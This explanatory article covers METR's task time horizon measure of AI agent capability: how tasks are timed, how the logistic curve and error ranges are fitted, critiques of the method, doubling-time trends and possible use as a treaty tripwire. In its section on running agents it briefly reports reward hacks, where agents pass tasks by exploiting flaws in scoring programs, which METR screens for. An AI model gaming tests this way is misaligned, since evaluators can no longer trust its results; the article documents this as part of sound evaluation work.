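# Task time horizons as a leading indicator of general AI capability

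## What a task time horizon is and what it is meant to indicate

A task time horizon measures how hard a task an artificial intelligence (AI) system can finish, expressed as human working time. A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure. The paper came from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

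METR tests AI agents. A language model by itself only takes in text and puts out text. Engineers turn it into an agent with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, such as a command line or file editor, and runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command, until it submits an answer or uses up its budget. The measured time horizon therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. When METR (2026) moved its tests to new software in January 2026, two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly lower than they had under the old setup.

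A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. A baseline is a timed attempt at one of those tasks by a skilled human. METR's baseliners are professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They start each task with as little context as a new hire or a freelancer would have, so "task length" always means a newcomer's time. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

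Suppose an office labels each of its odd jobs with the time a competent temp needs to do it: two minutes to look up a supplier's address, an hour to reconcile a month of receipts, a full day to plan a conference. An AI agent gets nearly all the two-minute jobs right, about half the one-hour jobs and hardly any of the day-long ones. Its 50% time horizon is one hour. The agent may need only five minutes for the receipts, but the horizon is still one hour because it is measured by the temp's time. The agent's 80% time horizon, the length of job it gets right four times out of five, would be shorter, perhaps fifteen minutes.

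METR's tasks come mostly from software. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, with the goal of a thirtyfold improvement, takes eight hours.

### Why METR proposed it

In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, David Rein, who co-wrote METR's paper on time horizons, described a problem with ordinary benchmarks. Models do badly on a new benchmark at first, but developers improve them until the best ones eventually get everything right except the questions that are themselves faulty. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning it no longer separates a good model from a better one. Somebody writes a harder test, but its scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. If one model got 90% on a common-sense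 quiz in 2018 and another got 40% on graduate-level science questions in 2024, the difference between the two scores doesn't measure how much models improved. Researchers could only compare the difficulty of the two tests by feel, and they disagreed.

Kwa and colleagues also objected that many benchmarks consist of artificial tasks with little economic value, and that their makers often select questions because current models fail on them, which skews any comparison with people. As a result, no single scale covered both GPT-2, from 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025.

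The time a person needs for a task provides such a scale. The quiz questions of the 2010s take a person a few seconds and today's agent tasks take hours, so both fit on one axis. Kwa and colleagues credit an earlier version of the idea to Richard Ngo, who in 2023 proposed ranking AI systems by how long a knowledgeable human would have to work to match them. They also point to related thoughts in 2020 reports by Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra. METR added measurements, timing people it paid to do the tasks and then running the models on the same ones.

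METR means a time horizon to indicate how long a piece of connected work an agent can get through. By 2025, models could solve olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can solve, but they still failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight, a weakness that exam-style benchmarks miss. Rein told AXRP that METR wanted to factor out expertise and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, or "agency more broadly", though Rein called this speculative. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that this may hide real differences in difficulty. People who can solve a simple differential equation take about as long to do so as people who can multiply two-digit numbers take to do a multiplication, yet the equation seems harder in some sense. The measure does leave out this kind of difficulty, so a time horizon indicates little about how rare the required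 knowledge is.

Human time is an imperfect measure of how difficult a task is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) supports using it to compare different kinds of tasks, but notes that some spatial reasoning puzzles take people moments and defeat AI systems, while AI systems quickly do other jobs that would take people an extremely long time. Equal multiples of human time also do not correspond to equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, the tasks barely got harder for the AIs. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

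### What a reading does not mean

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organisation publishes its measurements, explains that a two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to an agent working unattended for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour task might take an agent well under an hour. Adding short tasks together does not make a long one. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. The long tasks METR has in mind are ones such as debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

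A two-hour horizon also does not mean that the agent can do everything a person can do in two hours, or even that it has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task in METR's collection. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original task suite. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The spread is far wider outside software. In a January 2026 note for METR about misreadings of the work, one of the paper's main authors put horizons for operating a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times lower than those for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

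An agent fails about half of the tasks that are as long as its 50% time horizon, and someone has to check all of that work to find the failures. Managers therefore can't safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon, and assuming they can is the misreading most likely to lose somebody money. According to the METR note, some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because their errors have serious consequences and are hard to spot. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons were four to six times shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%. Nobody can yet measure a 99% horizon, which by the note's estimate would take around 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones among them. An agent whose horizon doubles may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix, so the supervision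 it needs does not fall by half.

### Readings from 2019 to 2026

The time horizons reported so far range from two seconds to about a working week. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the figure for Claude Opus 4.6. The latest figure comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The table takes that figure from a press summary, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which took it from the news outlet The Information and gave no success rate.

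| Model | Date | 50% time horizon (95% confidence interval) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9 minutes) | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes (32 to 106 minutes) | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) | METR |
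| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66 hours) | Cotra |
| Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week, on a suite with longer tasks (success rate not given) | Faisal |

The uncertainty intervals are as important as the estimates. When METR first put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, it was unclear, according to the January note, whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Estimates also depend on the task suite. GPT-5's rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, between the original suite and the January 2026 revision, though the model had not changed. The increase from 12 hours to a working week in the last two rows is therefore partly due to a change of test. Some change was unavoidable because the January suite was running out of tasks that the best models could not do, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on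 it were unreliable.

### Leading indicators and general capability

Economists classify indicators by whether they change before, with or after the wider economy. Building permits are a leading indicator because they rise before construction does. Industrial output is a coincident indicator, and unemployment usually lags. Classifying measures of AI this way requires choosing an outcome, such as AI that can do most of a research engineer's job. A fall in companies' hiring of engineers would lag that outcome, and observations of agents at work inside those companies would coincide with it. A time horizon would be a leading indicator only if it changed early enough for people to act before the outcome arrived.

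A single measurement describes a model on the day of the test, so advance warning has to come from extending the trend forward or from the delay between a model gaining an ability and people using it. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to estimate when time horizons would reach one working month, or 167 hours. They chose that threshold partly because new employees begin to create economic value at around that point, and an AI with such a horizon might learn the context of a job as they do.

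The claim that the horizon indicates general capability is also ambiguous in a second way. General capability here means ability across many different kinds of cognitive work. The claim could be read in three ways, and evidence for one reading may not be evidence for another.

METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It does not believe the boldest claim, that an agent's horizon is about the same in every field. Under that claim, an agent with an eight-hour horizon in software would also have a horizon of about eight hours in law, accounting or planning experiments.

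Equal growth means that time horizons in different fields double at the same pace, even if their lengths differ. An agent's horizon could go from one hour to two in software while going from one minute to two at operating a computer by sight. If equal growth held, one good measurement in a new field would be enough to estimate that field's trend from the software trend.

Scores on many different tests have a common factor if a single number per model predicts most of them. This happens when the models that do well on one test nearly always do well on the others. Psychologists similarly condense a person's scores on different mental tests. The research group Epoch AI calculates such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from many benchmarks. Abilities can share a common factor and still improve at very different rates. If horizons for operating a computer by sight rose by a tenth each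 time software horizons doubled, one number would still predict both. A top score also doesn't show that a model is good enough for a given job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Kwa and colleagues found that their models tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73, but nearly all those tasks were software and research engineering, so the figure is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

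### Compute caps and tripwires

These distinctions are useful to anyone who wants to limit AI by international agreement. One option is a compute cap, a limit on the number of computing operations (FLOP) that a developer may use to train a model. Inspectors can look for the chips, buildings and electricity that large-scale computing needs. But a cap limits capability, which is the actual concern, only indirectly. As training methods improve, developers get a more capable model from the same number of operations, and a better scaffold can add ability after training. Someone designing a cap would therefore want a separate measure of capability, to choose the limit and to notice when it has become too loose.

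A model's measured time horizon could also serve as a tripwire, a measurable condition that parties agree in advance will trigger a set response, such as a halt to training. Many leading developers have already committed to something similar, using measures of specific capabilities to decide which safeguards their models need. Between states that distrust each other, the measurement would have to withstand challenges from people with reasons to dispute it. If a treaty had set the limit at a 24-hour horizon, the best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 would have been half the limit, but the upper end of its confidence interval would have been almost three times the limit.

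## How a time horizon is calculated

METR calculates a time horizon by timing people on a set of tasks, running an agent several times on the same tasks, and fitting a curve to the agent's passes and failures. The horizon is one point on that curve. Every step involves judgement calls, some of which change the result by a third or more.

### Choosing the tasks

METR built its first task suite, TH1, for the March 2025 paper. It switched to a larger suite, TH1.1, in January 2026, and Kinniment and colleagues introduced TH2 in their November 2026 update. METR used TH1 and TH1.1 for its measurements until mid-2026, and both draw on the same three collections of tasks.

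| Collection | Task length | Tasks in TH1 | Tasks in TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | 1 minute to about 30 hours | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | 8 hours | 7 | 5 |
| Total | | 170 | 228 |

The software atomic actions (SWAA) are single steps in a programmer's work, such as picking which of four files most likely contains a password. METR wrote them because its other tasks take people at least a minute, and pre-2023 models failed all of those. HCAST, by far the largest collection, covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and some general reasoning. RE-Bench contains open-ended research problems in machine learning.

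For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53. It usually dropped or revised a task because the instructions were confusing, the scoring program had errors, or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31.

Many of the tasks belong to families of similar ones, such as crosswords of different sizes. An agent that can build a 3-by-3 crossword can probably build a 5-by-5 one too, so twenty crosswords don't provide twenty separate pieces of evidence. METR therefore divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

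### Timing people

HCAST baseliners work in the same computer environment as the agents, while METR records their screens and sound to prevent cheating. They earn a bonus for succeeding and another for being faster than other baseliners. RE-Bench baseliners instead had instructions to get the best score they could. METR assigned each of those tasks a length of eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. For SWAA, METR staff answered the questions in a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer.

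*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the first version of METR's paper, reports more than 800 human baselines totaling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the SWAA tasks, but only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks.

METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product. If one person needs 30 minutes and another two hours, the geometric mean is one hour, while the ordinary average is 75 minutes. The choice of average matters because baseline times vary a lot from person to person. In the January note on misreadings of its work, METR (2026) put the effect of switching to ordinary averages at about 25%.

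Throwing out the failed attempts is harder to defend. METR does so because baseliners often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But if someone works for six hours and gives up, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, and discarding the attempt makes the task look shorter than it is. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the failed attempts and got horizons 28 to 47% longer.

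When a task has no successful baseline, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes after consulting an expert. Estimates covered 21 tasks in TH1 and 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, including most of the very long ones.

Horizons also depend on who the baseliners are. Engineers at a leading AI lab would be faster than METR's contractors, so timing them instead would shorten the measured length of every task and therefore every horizon. ErnestScribbler calculated that if METR's baseliners were all too slow or too fast by as much as individual people typically differ, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time would barely change, because every model's horizon would shift by about the same factor.

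### Running the agent

METR first tries a new model on a small, separate set of tasks, where its staff choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as a broken tool. They then run the agent on the full suite, with six independent runs per task in the current procedure and about eight in the 2025 paper. A run ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

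METR counts each run as a pass or a fail. Some tasks have only those two outcomes. Others produce a continuous score, which METR converts using a pass mark meant to represent human performance. An agent that gets most of the way to the pass mark on an eight-hour RE-Bench problem therefore receives the same result as an agent that made no progress.

METR then looks for reward hacks, which are runs where an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. METR also checks that the agent had enough tokens, since an agent that ran out would look weaker than it is. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the test software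 breaks or a task needs fixing.

### Fitting the curve

METR now has a length for each task and a success rate for the agent on each task. Success falls as tasks get longer, and METR describes the fall with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for probabilities:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the task's length, and h and β describe the agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are (h/t)^β. If β = 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds.

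Maximum likelihood estimation, done separately for each agent, finds the pair of values that would have made the agent's actual record most probable. Because the formula uses the logarithm of human time, going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from one hour to two. Kwa and colleagues had some empirical support for using the logarithm, since a straight line in it accounted for about 83% of the variation in success rates averaged over models.

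Turning the formula around gives the horizon for any success rate p:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an agent with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is found by setting p = 0.8. Then 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and raising that to the power 1/0.6 gives about 0.1, so the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, a tenth of the 50% horizon. On a 40-hour task, the bracket in the first formula is 0.6 × (2.48 − 3.69), or about −0.72, and the predicted success rate is 33%. This rate is an extrapolation, because no task in TH1.1 is longer than 30 hours.

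The 80% horizon of 1.2 hours is far below the 50% horizon of 12 hours because the slope is shallow. When success declines slowly with task length, tasks must be much shorter for the success rate to rise from 50% to 80%. With β = 1, the same agent would have an 80% horizon of three hours and a 23% chance of completing the 40-hour task. Both slopes are realistic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons in the 2025 paper, 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, imply a slope of about 1, and METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 is close to h = 12 hours and β = 0.6.

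The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results anywhere in the suite affect both the 50% and 80% horizons. The 80% horizon is therefore not a separate measurement of reliability. Suppose the agent improves only on the longest tasks. The fit might then move to h = 16 hours and β = 0.5, which would raise the 50% horizon by a third but lower the 80% horizon from 1.2 hours to one, even though the agent hasn't got worse at anything. METR acknowledges this problem and describes the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought, added as a robustness check.

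### Where the error ranges come from

METR calculates its 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the time horizon many times on random resamples of the data. In each round, METR draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, so one family may appear twice and another not at all. It draws tasks within those families, and runs within those tasks, in the same way. It then fits a new curve to the sample and calculates the horizon. The 2025 paper used 10,000 rounds and took the middle 95% of the horizons as the interval.

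The interval mainly reflects how much the horizon estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite. More long tasks make it narrower. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 21 hours on TH1 and about 12 hours on TH1.1. Because all the agents face the same tasks, their errors are correlated, so an unusually easy set of four-hour tasks would raise every horizon. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon, and a comparison of two models is somewhat more reliable than either model's estimate alone.

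Bootstrapping doesn't account for uncertainty in the task lengths or for the possibility that the logistic curve has the wrong shape. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, adding the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14%, which is modest given how wide they already were. The shape of the curve is a bigger concern for the strongest models.

### What the modelling choices do to a reading

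In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The software had been applying regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values, to the slope, which made every curve a little too shallow. A strong agent passes most of the suite, so most of its data lie on the upper part of the curve. If the curve falls too slowly from there, it reaches 50% at too long a task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Earlier models' horizons changed less, and those of the weakest models tended to rise.

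A March 2026 METR note on its modelling assumptions tests how failures on very short tasks affect the estimated horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, but real agents occasionally fail them. Maximum likelihood estimation heavily penalises a failure to which the curve gave a one-in-a-thousand chance, and the fit can avoid the penalty only by flattening the entire curve. When METR edited Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited record was strictly better than the real one. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

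A few failures on trivial tasks had therefore added three hours to the reported time horizon. This happens mainly to agents whose horizons are close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. There are no tasks of 50 or 100 hours to constrain the curve at the long end, so results on short tasks strongly influence its shape.

METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. One multiplied every predicted probability by 0.995, so that even the easiest task carried some risk of failure. Another forced all agents to share a single slope. Several replaced the logistic curve with a different shape, and a few assumed almost nothing about the curve's shape. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most of them made the 50% horizon shorter.

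To compare the methods, METR left out one task family at a time, fitted the curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the agent's results on the missing family. The single shared slope did best, so the separate slopes METR fits may be mostly noise. If every agent has the same slope, then every agent's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, and publishing both gives no extra information.

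METR estimated that 80% of individual baseline attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. These errors don't cancel out at the extremes. A task labeled 20 hours is more likely to be a 12-hour task that somebody overestimated than a 30-hour task that somebody underestimated, because the suite contains more 12-hour tasks than 30-hour ones. The longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than their labels, and the best agents get too much credit for passing them.

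METR estimated the size of this effect using simulation-extrapolation. It added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to the horizons that error-free lengths would give. The next table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6. Except for the 12-hour figure, the values before adjustment are calculated from the percentage changes METR reported.

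| Curve | 50% horizon before adjustment | 50% horizon after | 80% horizon before adjustment | 80% horizon after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope (METR's standard) | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | about 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | about 11 h | 7 h 4 min | about 1 h 17 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Logistic, one slope for all agents | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | about 1 h 36 min | 1 h 30 min |
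| Weibull | about 11 h | 6 h 49 min | about 1 h 8 min | 1 h 14 min |

After the adjustment, all four curves give horizons of about seven to eight hours, which makes 12 hours look high. But the adjustment is uncertain. When METR added roughly as much error as the data already contain, the horizon in individual simulations rose by between 0% and 150%. Counting the failed human attempts would also lengthen horizons by about as much as this correction shortens them. All the 50% horizons in the table lie within METR's existing interval for Opus 4.6, which is 5.3 to 66 hours.

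METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices. Only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to 30 hours, so a small number of them can change an estimate substantially. For example, leaving out the 34 tasks with public descriptions lowers Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon by 40%.

### Human time and difficulty for an AI

Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, used item-response theory in the October 2026 reanalysis, which found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AIs. The method comes from educational testing and estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here, the 26 AIs are the pupils and the 228 tasks are the questions.

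Each AI has one ability score and each task has one difficulty score, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. A flexible curve, shared by all AIs, converts the time a task takes humans into its expected difficulty, though individual tasks and whole task families can be harder or easier than their length suggests. METR had already tried flexible curves, but it fitted a separate one to each agent and saw no improvement. A shared curve can be fitted to far more data.

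The new models predicted results on held-out tasks better than the shared-slope logistic curve did on all twelve measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the new estimates for several of these fell outside METR's 95% intervals. AIs with horizons of several hours are past the flat stretch, and their estimates changed less.

When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the ability numbers and plotted them without converting them into human time, the points almost coincided with METR's published horizons, and matched them better than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's curve may therefore be a good measure of ability at software tasks even where its hours and minutes are inaccurate. Nobody knows how ability converts into human time for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the fairly straight relationship above 30 minutes should continue past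 30 hours, and a new set of long tasks could easily have a flat or steep stretch of its own.

They also found that agents are more consistent from run to run than the standard curve predicts. If every run were an independent draw with the probability given by the curve, an agent would pass all its runs or fail all its runs on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure was 83%. Most of the uncertainty about whether an agent will complete a two-hour task therefore comes from which task it is, and running the agent again on the same task tells us little more.

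Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so "80% success" is ambiguous. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026), distinguishes two meanings. In the "typical" sense, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length. In the "marginal" sense, it has an 80% chance of completing a task picked at random from those of that length, which might be one it never gets right. The marginal horizon is about ten times shorter in Moss's model, because the agent's success on other tasks has to make up for its failures on the hard ones. Moss takes METR's figure to be roughly the typical one, but this is debatable because METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks pooled together, which seems closer to the marginal sense. In either case, a manager choosing which jobs to hand over to an agent would want the marginal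 figure, unless they can identify the hard tasks beforehand.

### Why success falls with length

This calculation doesn't explain why an agent that can do an eight-hour task should fail at a sixteen-hour one. If the longer task is just two eight-hour tasks in a row, the agent could do one and then the other.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a very simple answer in May 2025. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, failing any step ruins the whole, and the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human working time. Statisticians call this risk the hazard rate. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

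P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured ratio at 80% was 0.25, which is close enough to the prediction given the noise.

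Ord's formula has one adjustable number where METR's has two. It fitted the 2025 data about as well, but it fits later results less well. For an agent with a 12-hour half-life, it predicts an 80% horizon of almost four hours, whereas METR's curve for Opus 4.6 gives a little over one. The formula also fits human results poorly. METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so it predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from earlier mistakes.

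In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits the change of mind to Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last:

P(success) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

The number s sets the time scale, and κ describes how the hazard changes during a task. When κ = 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls over time, as with a new machine that is most likely to break in its first week. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout the task but nearly the same κ.

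The same curve can appear whether or not the hazard falls as an agent works. If the hazard does fall, an agent that has survived the first few hours of a long task would be unlikely to fail later.

Suppose a suite has equal numbers of fiddly and routine tasks at each length. The agent's hazard is constant within each group, with a half-life of 1 hour on the fiddly tasks and 16 hours on the routine ones. Its average success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour tasks. If a single constant hazard applied to all the tasks, the eight-hour rate would be only 8%. The actual rate is higher because the agent still passes most of the routine tasks at eight hours, though it fails nearly all the fiddly ones. Someone who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the risk declines during a task.

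Ord had pointed out this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026) that if an agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards could produce exactly METR's logistic curve for that agent. Below a quarter, mixtures of tasks with falling hazards or with rising hazards could produce it too. The same holds for a Weibull curve with κ below 1. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which mixture is correct, since even a perfectly measured curve is compatible with all of them. The curve combines results from different tasks, each at its own single length, so it doesn't show how risk changes within a task.

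Repeated runs of the same task give some evidence about whether the hazard changes during a task. Under a constant hazard, completing a one-hour task twice in a row carries the same total risk as completing a two-hour version once. If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour of the long version is safer than the first, so two one-hour runs are as risky as a single run of more than two hours. If the hazard rises, they are as risky as a single run of less than two hours. Zhao applied this reasoning to about 64,000 individual runs that METR has published. For the median model on TH1.1, two successes on a one-hour task were as likely as one success on a task of about 1.6 hours, which suggests a rising hazard.

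None of Zhao's main analyses found clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models on TH1, the data suggested a rising hazard, as you would expect if mistakes pile up. But that evidence disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao restricted TH1.1 to tasks that METR had timed on people. The result also depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm: that separate runs of a task are independent, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task behaves like a short one that goes on for longer. The last assumption is doubtful for software, where an eight-hour project may be difficult from the start.

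The declining hazard is therefore unproven, and Ord's original constant hazard may still hold within each task. To settle the question, researchers would need to run agents repeatedly on the same task cut to several lengths, perhaps inserting errors to see whether the agents recover.

### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon

The dispute has practical consequences at high reliability. For the agent with a 12-hour horizon, Ord's constant hazard model gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while the logistic curve with β = 0.6 gives about 20 seconds. The Weibull curve tends to give an even shorter one, and Ord cites a case where its 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. The logistic and Weibull curves fit METR's data almost equally well because they nearly coincide in the middle, where the data are informative, and separate only at the ends. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because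 the mechanism behind it seems more plausible, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

The alternative is to measure reliability directly, without a curve, but this would require hundreds of nearly flawless tasks in each range of lengths, and METR has far fewer. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and the calculation would put every agent's 99% horizon at zero. The tasks would also have to be very short. METR's 20-second tasks are only multiple-choice questions and small completions, so a 99% horizon of that length would be very weak evidence of whether an agent can be trusted with a job.

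METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have had nearly identical doubling times. This is reasonable, but the similar doubling times are weaker evidence than they seem, because METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve.

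## How fast the horizon has grown and why

Estimates of the doubling time range from about three months to about seven, mainly because they start in different years and use different tasks. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line:

log₂ h = a + d/T

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date in days after some starting point, a sets the height of the line and T is the doubling time in days. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and faster growth as a steeper one. Nguyen and Fithian note that the horizon calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force the points onto a line. Their reanalysis did not challenge the exponential growth.

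### Successive estimates

Kwa and colleagues estimated in March 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR published six estimates of the doubling time with TH1.1 in January 2026, covering models released up to November 2025. The table adds the annual growth that each doubling time implies.

| Models released since | Task suite | Doubling time | 95% confidence interval | Growth per year |
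|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | TH1 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2019 | TH1.1, with TH1 horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 196 days | – | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | TH1 | 165 days | 129 to 211 days | 4.6-fold |
| 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | TH1 | 109 days | – | 10-fold |
| 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | – | 17-fold |

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The new doubling time is almost the same as the TH1 estimate for models since 2024 and longer than the TH1.1 estimate. Horizons have therefore kept growing at roughly the pace of 2024 and 2025, though the change in tasks rules out a closer comparison.

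The start date matters so much because horizons hardly grew in 2023. On TH1.1, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November version 3.6 minutes. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, reached only 5 or 6 minutes, but by February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached an hour. A trend line that starts in 2024 covers little except this climb, so it is steeper than one that starts in 2023 and includes the lull. Both lines describe their periods accurately, but an analyst who picks the start date after seeing the lull will get a fast trend.

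A few new models can also change the estimated doubling time. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. METR's later TH1 estimate for the two years together is shorter than either, at 109 days. Much of the difference is probably because METR included models from late 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of 289 minutes.

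### How a new task suite changed the trend

The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days in TH1 to 131 in TH1.1, making growth look about a quarter faster. Time horizon estimates fell for older models, by 35% and 57% for the two versions of GPT-4, but rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. These changes made the trend line steeper. The two fits also used somewhat different sets of models, because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33.

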